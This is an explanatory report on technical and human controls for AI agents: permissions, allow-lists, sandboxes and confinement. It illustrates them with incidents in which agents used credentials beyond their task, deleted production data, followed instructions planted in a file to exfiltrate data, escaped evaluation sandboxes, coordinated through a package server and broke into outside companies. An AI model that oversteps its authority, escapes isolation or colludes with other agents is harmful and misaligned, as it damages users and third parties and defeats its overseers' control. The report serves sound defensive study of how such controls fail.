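# Technical and human controls for AI systems: what each needs and how each fails

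## What a control is, and what makes it technical or human

In AI safety, a control is anything that keeps an AI system's actions within set limits by preventing, detecting or stopping harmful ones. Technical controls are mechanisms, such as a file permission, a sealed-off test machine or a program that refuses certain commands. Human controls are people who approve actions one at a time, watch a system at work or switch it off. The need for controls has become more urgent with the spread of AI agents, which work towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent's mistakes take effect without a person carrying them out.

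In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent's task involved only the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token for the hosting provider Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held production data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request to Railway deleted the database and all the volume's backups in nine seconds.

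A mechanism or a person could have stepped in at several points:

| Step | What a mechanism could have done | What a person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches files and finds the token | Hidden every file outside the task | Refused a request to read the file |
| The agent issues the delete command | Blocked the command | Read the command and refused it |
| The request reaches the provider | Rejected a token that lacked the authority to delete | Declined to confirm the deletion |
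| The volume disappears | Kept a copy out of the agent's reach | Noticed the loss and restored the copy |

### The control loop

Most entries in the table involve the same three jobs, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing means taking in information about what the agent is doing, decision-making means deciding what should happen, and intervention means carrying out that decision. The three run in a loop, because each intervention changes what there is to sense next. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. If the thermometer is faulty, the room will not stay at the right temperature, even if the wiring and boiler work well.

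Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To do this, a person or organisation needs a working loop, the ability to set and revise its goals, a system whose parts pursue goals compatible with its own, and enough different responses to meet the disturbances that the surroundings can produce. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this last requirement requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year, however powerful its boiler. Control depends on the variety a system will exercise in operation (its effective variety), which can be much less than what it is capable of (its intrinsic variety). For example, an emergency stop adds nothing to effective variety if no operator dares to press it.

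Controls on AI agents often lack variety in their responses, and this is easy to overlook. A filter that can only allow or block actions has enough responses if blocking is always safe. But an agent halfway through moving records between databases may do harm whether it continues or stops, and then the filter cannot prevent the harm.

Control in this sense is also relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if *s* can reliably achieve *g* and "no" otherwise. The same organisation can get a "yes" for one goal and a "no" for another. PocketOS had a system for getting staging work done quickly, but that system did not reliably keep customers' data. Calling a control effective therefore means little unless the harm it is meant to stop is named.

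### Who decides at the moment of action

Technical and human controls differ in how the decision about an action is made. In a technical control, a mechanism determines whether the action goes ahead at the moment it is attempted, while a human control depends on a person's judgement at that moment or soon after. The origin and execution of a control don't distinguish the two kinds, because people design every mechanism and machinery carries out nearly every human command.

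Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how little may separate technical and human controls in practice. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system by default confines the agent's changes to its working folder and keeps it off the network, and the agent must ask before it goes further. One line in a settings file determines whether those requests go to the user or to a reviewer model. Switching from the user to the model leaves the limits and the requirement to ask in place, but it turns a human control into a technical one, which fails in different ways.

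*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes what each kind of control needs and how it fails. Technical controls need a fully specified environment and enough visibility into the system's state. They fail when the specification has gaps, the control itself is faulty, or the control is deliberately bypassed. Human controls need attention, training, suitable incentives, a usable interface, and an AI whose behaviour a person can interpret. They fail through alert fatigue, boredom, loss of skill, and slow detection.

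An instruction in a prompt works as a request rather than a control. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a developer who told an agent in September 2026, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds, though nobody has independently verified the account. The reported cause was a Windows junction, a folder entry that leads to a different folder, which made the originals appear to be in scope. If so, the agent may have misjudged which files were the copy rather than disobeyed. The instruction could not correct that error because the agent itself was applying it. If the agent had lacked permission to write to the originals, the operating system would have refused the deletion even if the agent mistook them for the copy.

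Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The surrounding program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Manheim and Homewood instead count a system prompt, and the training that makes a model refuse, as controls exercised in advance, so that a user who removes them has circumvented a control. That fairly describes what developers intend, but a restraint that relies on the model's own judgement will tend to fail when that judgement fails, which is when people most need the restraint. In this report, a technical control therefore has to sit outside the model whose actions it limits.

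An emergency-stop button is a human control, although everything after the press is mechanical. Even with a flawless circuit, the machine keeps running until someone notices the problem and decides to press the button. The same circuit becomes a technical control if a heat sensor triggers it instead.

The person who writes an allow-list, a list of permitted actions, makes the judgement in advance, and it covers the cases they had in mind. A program compares each command with the list at the moment of action, so the control is technical. Claude Code users can turn a human control into a technical one themselves. When Claude Code shows a permission prompt for a command, the user can answer "yes" or "yes, and don't ask again". A plain "yes" is a human control. The longer answer typically saves a rule, and the program then allows matching commands in later sessions on the same project without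 anyone reviewing them.

A trained model that approves or refuses another agent's actions is a technical control, because no person judges the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such reviewer, which takes the user's place. Like a human approver, though, a trained model can err on any case. An engineer can read a list of rules and work out which commands will never match, but nobody can do that with a trained model.

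### Further distinctions

A deterministic control, such as a list, gives the same verdict on the same input every time, so an agent that finds a harmful action it allows can get through at every attempt. A probabilistic control, such as a trained reviewer, misses some share *p* of harmful actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful actions gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and a hundred harmful attempts, that chance is about 63%. It may well be higher for an agent that adjusts its next attempt after each refusal.

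Controls also differ in when they act. A preventing control stops the action, a detecting control identifies it, and a correcting control repairs the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, arrange the corresponding strategies around four system states: working properly, in error internally, failed safely, and failed unsafely. Engineers can try to keep a system out of the error state, or bring it back before the error becomes a failure. If neither works, they can try to make it fail safely, as when a faulty train stops. Recovery from an unsafe failure is the last resort, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not think it directly applicable where the harm would be irreversible.

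A correcting control helps only if it survives the event it is meant to correct. According to Cross, the law professor William Baude asked Claude on 4 November 2026 to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, a current syllabus and a year of other notes were gone. Baude recovered everything because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not change or delete them. At PocketOS, the volume's backups were lost along with the volume.

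The terms for human controls describe when the person acts. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, but has to keep pace with the agent; at PocketOS, that would have meant noticing, understanding and acting within nine seconds. Being in the loop guarantees little by itself. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which someone's job is to approve a decision the computer has in effect already made, which gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight.

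They also object that laws and standards blur the distinction between "control" and "oversight". They propose using "control" for what operates before or during an action to prevent failure, and "oversight" for what comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. Oversight works through detection, repair and incentives to do better next time. Auditing old logs and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, are both oversight. Neither stops a harmful action unless someone follows it up with a control. The distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector who rejects faulty goods can be seen as overseeing a production line, or as part of a larger line that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood classify the person on the loop as active oversight, but by the definition above, that person is a human control for as long as they can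 still stop the action.

### Why engineers rank barriers above procedures

Workplace safety has a settled preference for mechanisms over measures that rely on people. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, US public-health guidance, ranks five kinds of measure from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and rest breaks, and protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". A guard over a saw blade, unlike a rule about where to put one's hands, protects a tired worker as well as an alert one. For an AI agent, elimination would mean leaving no production token where the agent can find it. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach, corresponds to an engineering control,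 and an approval procedure to an administrative one.

The ranking depends on conditions, some of which the CDC lists. It says the most effective engineering controls block the hazard at its source, prevent users from interfering with them, and do not make the work harder. Software controls often fall short on the last two. Codex, for example, has a setting nicknamed "yolo" that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI advises against it, but a developer tired of interruptions has an obvious reason to turn it on.

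Controls for fumes and saw blades also assume, without needing to say so, that the hazard will not look for a way around them. But when the PocketOS agent ran into the credential mismatch, it went on to use a key that nobody had given it for the task.

A barrier also requires someone to have specified the hazard beforehand, in terms that a mechanism can check. Bloomfield and Rushby favour surrounding AI components with simpler, conventionally engineered guards, because such guards can support strong confidence in the whole system while assuming very little about the AI. They concede that many guards need AI themselves. The guard on a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles, so it takes on some of the unreliability it was supposed to contain. Barriers are a sound default where the hazard is well understood and doesn't change. For an agent on an open-ended task, preferring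 them needs a new justification.

### The form of a safety argument

Such an argument has a standard shape: if conditions A, B and C hold, harm H does not occur. The conditions are the control's enabling conditions, the things that must be true of the system, its surroundings or its operators. A failure mode is a typical way in which one of them turns out to be false. Manheim and Homewood recommend that developers document every control in much this way, and they point out that merely reporting a human in the loop does not show that anyone is meaningfully supervising the system. For PocketOS, a technical version might run:

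- A: every credential the agent can reach is valid for staging only;
- B: the hosting provider checks that restriction on every request;
- C: no production data sits in staging storage.

If all three hold, the agent does not delete the production database. In the PocketOS incident, A was false because the agent had found a token with sweeping authority over the account, which Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls a root token.

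An argument of this form can fail because one of its conditions is false or because the list of conditions is incomplete. Here the list is incomplete. A, B and C protect the database only if the provider is the agent's sole route to it, and a direct connection from staging would defeat all three. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many of the worst engineering failures to a system boundary drawn too narrowly, so that every component works as specified but their interactions cause harm.

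If a condition is false, we can no longer rule out the harm, though it may still not happen. If the list of conditions is complete, the chance of harm is at most the sum of the chances that each condition fails. For example, if four conditions each fail in 1% of cases, the chance of harm is at most 4%, whether or not the failures are connected.

For a human control to prevent the same harm, the agent must pause before every deletion, the person it asks must be able to see that the volume holds production data, and that person must refuse. Engineering can ensure that the agent pauses and can improve what the person sees, but the refusal still depends on the person.

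## Programmed constraints: permissions, limits and blocked actions

A programmed constraint is a written rule that a program outside the AI model enforces to permit, block or limit an action. Examples include file permissions, lists of approved commands and spending caps.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of how to enforce such rules long predates AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but existing operating systems could not stop a malicious user who was allowed to log in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a checkpoint that compares every attempt to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and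 entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

An AI agent is in much the same position as that user. It has a legitimate login, it can write and run its own programs, and nobody can be sure in advance what it will try.

Anderson set three requirements for a working reference monitor:

- nothing can tamper with it;
- it checks every attempt, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

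The Honeywell 635, a mainframe of the time, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program that needed to read or write data had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

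Size matters because attacking a system is a poor way to show that it is secure. Anderson pointed out that hired attackers can reveal a flaw by getting in, but their failure doesn't show that the system has none.

A reference monitor must also identify who is making each request, which Anderson's design assumes it can do. Access tokens make this hard because the system treats anyone who presents a token as its owner. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, explains that the server treated the agent's delete request just like one from a deployment script.

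### Least privilege, lists and numeric limits

Even a sound monitor gives little protection if the list it enforces was drawn up carelessly. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder offered principles for drawing up such lists in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975; reprinted in part in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, applies the principle to folders. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), it can open a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting.

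An allow-list permits only the actions listed on it, while a deny-list permits everything except the actions listed. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allow-lists because a missing entry blocks a legitimate action, which the user soon notices, whereas an entry missing from a deny-list permits a harmful action, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Deny-lists are especially weak against an agent that can write code, because if the usual delete command is blocked, the agent can still write a short script that deletes the same files.

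A numeric limit caps an amount or a count, so it works without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. A £500 limit on payments bounds the loss from any one payment, even if the payment is a kind of fraud nobody foresaw. But the limit has to apply to the right quantity. A hundred payments of £499 would all pass, for a total of £49,900, unless the program also capped the running total. Limits can also cap repeated attempts. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a trained model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The agent therefore can't keep trying variations on a refused action indefinitely.

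A programmed constraint prevents a given harm if the rule's terms can describe the harm, every route to the harm passes through the checkpoint, the permission is no broader than the task, and the rule is outside the model.

### Harms the rule does not describe

Claude Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and an allow-list determines which internet addresses that code can reach. The list included the address of Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. According to Anthropic, an outside party reported a way to steal files through this entry. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them using the attacker's key. The allow-list permitted the upload because it went to an approved address, and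 the files arrived in the attacker's account.

The harm occurred even though the agent obeyed the rule. The rule limited which addresses data could be sent to, but the harm depended on who received the data, and many customers shared the approved address. Anthropic now suggests thinking of an allow-list entry as a grant of capability. Approving an address approves every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account.

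Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second checkpoint, which passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token. The checkpoint had to be inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's when they reach the servers, so the servers could not have filtered them by origin.

Rules about files and commands can have the same weakness. A folder can contain a link that leads outside it, as happened with the 48,000 deleted files, so a program that checks the path before following the link may approve the wrong file. A command that sends code to a private shared repository, which is routine, may look the same as one that leaks the code to a public repository. Engineers can often close such gaps by giving the check more facts, such as where a link leads or who can read a repository, but they first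 have to realise that those facts matter.

### Routes around the checkpoint

Saltzer and Schroeder called for "complete mediation", in which the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Railway's protection against accidental deletion fell short of this. Users who deleted a storage volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through Railway's API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately.

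This gap had already affected at least one other customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a 2026 thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would have the same window. This gives the system an option between allowing a deletion and refusing it, because it can accept the deletion and reverse it later.

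Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the folder's settings file before asking. A settings file can make the program run a command automatically, so an attacker could put one in a shared code repository and run a command on the machine of anyone who opened it. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in code that ran before the user had consented, and fixed them by delaying that code until after the user answers.

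Reusing the result of an earlier check can also let through actions that a new check would block. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that do this to save time, because the correct result may have changed since. Choosing "don't ask again" in Claude Code reuses an earlier approval in this way. Approving an online tool once carries the same risk, because its operator can later change what the tool does.

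### Permissions broader than the task

The PocketOS agent found a token that Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says he had created to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete any volume in the account, and he says nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him of this. On the Saturday morning after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, later recovered all the data.

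Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but conceded that the website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which parts of an account they can reach, and he doesn't mention one that could manage domains without being able to delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the database.

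Users also write overly broad permissions themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. These two permissions differ little in practice, because a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs.

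Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, nearly half of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission, and in the second, about a quarter had. Either way, one broad entry makes the whole allow-list broad, and many of these lists no longer restricted much. Anthropic published the figures to argue for auto mode, which ignores such broad rules while it is switched on.

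Agents can be just as careless. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

### Limits that exist only in the prompt

The PocketOS agent's instructions included safety rules. When asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and admitted breaking it. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the rules did not stop the agent.

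In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents exceed their authority when nothing outside the model stops them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks, in settings from travel to healthcare. For each task they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there from the user's account. The test environment made both the permitted and the forbidden actions possible.

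The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the programs that let a model act as an agent). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low, 19.1% at high). In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient procedure (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

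Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the "user" was another model, which reliably refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came after the first violation.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk for everyday work when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. Their tasks come from known failures, and each puts some pressure on the agent. *SNARE* (2026), a separate set of tests for coding agents, found a similar rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but its scenarios are also designed to provoke overstepping. Zhang and colleagues also excluded any text that would reveal the boundary, so their result mainly measures how often agents fail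 to infer a limit. It is weaker evidence of how often they break one that the user has stated explicitly.

Telling an agent what it is authorised to do can greatly reduce overstepping. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included such a statement. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without the statement and in none of those with it. Qu and colleagues think that the agent was matching the wording of the statement and had stopped working out the boundary for itself. If so, the protection covers only the limits written in the prompt.

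Instructions also fail when an attacker writes them. In a test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request appeared to come from the user. A rule blocking that connection or denying access to the credentials file would have worked no matter who wrote the prompt.

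Not every limit can be moved out of the prompt, however, because some are too unclear to write as rules. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks the agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. In one run, the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human judge thought this went too far, but an AI judge did not. The rule would have been hard to write beforehand, since the judges disagreed even after seeing exactly what happened.

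### Limits that change behaviour

A limit can also affect how people or agents behave as they approach it. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5% move in a day in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day. The pause was supposed to let investors calm down.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% and trading paused. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, in the day's heaviest trading. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before the full-day halt locked them in. On 7 January both limits tripped again, and the market closed after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?*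 (2016). BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) records that the regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

The rule worked exactly as written both times. But once the index had fallen 5%, the second limit gave investors a reason to sell immediately, because anyone who waited risked being unable to sell at all. A spokesman for the regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, 2016). How much it contributed to the fall remains uncertain, since nobody can rerun those days without it. Analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together, which suggests that different ones might have worked better.

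Agents can also respond to an obstacle by looking for a way around it. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which the automated reviewer refused to allow. No rule had blocked the first upload, but a refusal could have prompted the same search for another route. Tests of a constraint therefore need to check what the agent does after a refusal, as well as whether the refusal works.

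### Where constraints hold

A program applies a rule the same way to every request, without the lapses that boredom or fatigue cause in people. A rule that correctly describes a harmful action also blocks it regardless of why it was attempted. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the agent's environment, so they can't leak from there through a careless user, an attacker or a model taking a shortcut.

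## Sandboxes and other forms of isolation

Isolation limits what a system can reach, whereas a programmed constraint limits which actions it may take. If an agent's machine has no connection to a database, the agent can't delete the database from there, even with a command nobody thought to forbid. Engineers still have to know what they want to protect, but they don't have to foresee every way the agent could damage it.

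Most isolated systems still need some openings, such as a connection for downloading software. Each opening needs a rule for what may pass through it, and these rules have the same weaknesses as other programmed constraints.

### Types of isolation

A process sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a program and any others it starts. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the working folder and sends their network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. The sandbox relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to enforce these restrictions, and on the part of Claude Code that decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious prompt or a tired user's approval can lead Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox.

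A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, but usually shares the kernel with everything else on that machine. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let the program escape. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the machine it ran on.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the real computer. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside its kernel and would survive such a takeover, while the other four might not.

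Outbound network controls, such as firewalls and proxies, restrict which traffic can leave. They rely on all traffic passing through them and on every approved destination being harmless. The second condition failed when an attacker's instructions caused Claude Cowork users' files to be sent to an approved address.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs both file isolation and network isolation. A hijacked agent could send login keys to an outside server if its network access weren't restricted. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

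In Anthropic's internal use, the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that stayed within the sandbox's boundary. This figure doesn't measure safety. For those commands, the sandbox replaced a person's approval, which is a good exchange only if the agent can't get past the boundary.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described the difficulty of isolating a program long before AI agents existed. It considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Such leaks are harder to detect than poor work, which shows up in wrong answers, because they usually leave no evidence.

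Some leaks are obvious, such as when a program writes the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Lampson called these storage channels. The program could also encode data in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

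A confined program would leak nothing if it called no other program, but Lampson thought a ban on such calls "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well. The customer should determine what goes into the remaining legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down.

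Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte file would take about three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. AI agents make the task harder because they can look for channels themselves, and because people usually want to stop them from both leaking data and acting on the outside world.

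### The argument for a sandbox

An agent can't harm anything outside a sandbox if the boundary is configured as people believe and the software enforcing it has no flaw that the agent can find. Nobody can be sure of either in a complex system, so it also helps if the agent can do its task inside the boundary, because it then has less reason to test the boundary. It helps too if someone would notice a breach, because they may be able to limit the damage.

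Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 tested all four premises. They happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. The safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking would have hidden what they could do, so the companies had switched those safeguards off, which left isolation as the main control.

### An open boundary at Anthropic

Irregular, a company that builds security tests, supplied Anthropic with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's machine to retrieve hidden text. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the companies had left internet access open without either of them knowing.

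Anthropic began checking its records only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but it isn't the chance of an attack when a run has an open connection, because many of the other runs may not have had one.

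The review also missed a case. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the records, and they overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In the four incidents:

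- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
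- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The last three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

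In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the false statement in the prompt for the attacks. Its later assessment retracted this explanation, which had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models were given. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

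An accurate prompt might therefore have restrained Opus 4.7, but none of the three models was reliable enough to make up for an open connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. That seems right, since none of the models had to break through the sandbox to get out.

### A flaw in the boundary at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. They could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online.

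OpenAI had confined the agents but not the server they could call, so under Lampson's transitivity rule the arrangement was safe only if the server was trustworthy. The agents could also use the server as a storage channel by leaving messages there for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

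A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the package server and reached the internet through it | An internal team saw signs of both, but the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation; they advised that it did not have to stop |
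| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, rebuilt the server and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation; on 20 July it made the connection with Hugging Face |

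At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI fixed the flaw its staff found on 5 July, but the agents were back online about a day after the evaluations restarted. A sandbox needs to have no flaws the agents can find, but repairs remove only the flaws people already know about.

Anthropic concluded from experience with its own products that standard isolation software tends to hold and that failures occur in custom-built parts. The OpenAI incident complicates this conclusion. Artifactory was an off-the-shelf product, but its purpose was to distribute packages, and as METR understands it, its makers did not specifically design it to keep users' activity separate. A component's record of containing attackers is probably a better guide to whether it will hold than how widely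 people use it.

### Tasks that agents cannot do inside

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some may be impossible because the vulnerability doesn't allow a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

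Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also joined the message board more often. Agents tend to work longer on hard tasks, so the figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

The earliest signs of trouble had a similar cause. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried to get online by breaking into the package server, and failed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding unintended routes like this, which may have taught the models to look for them.

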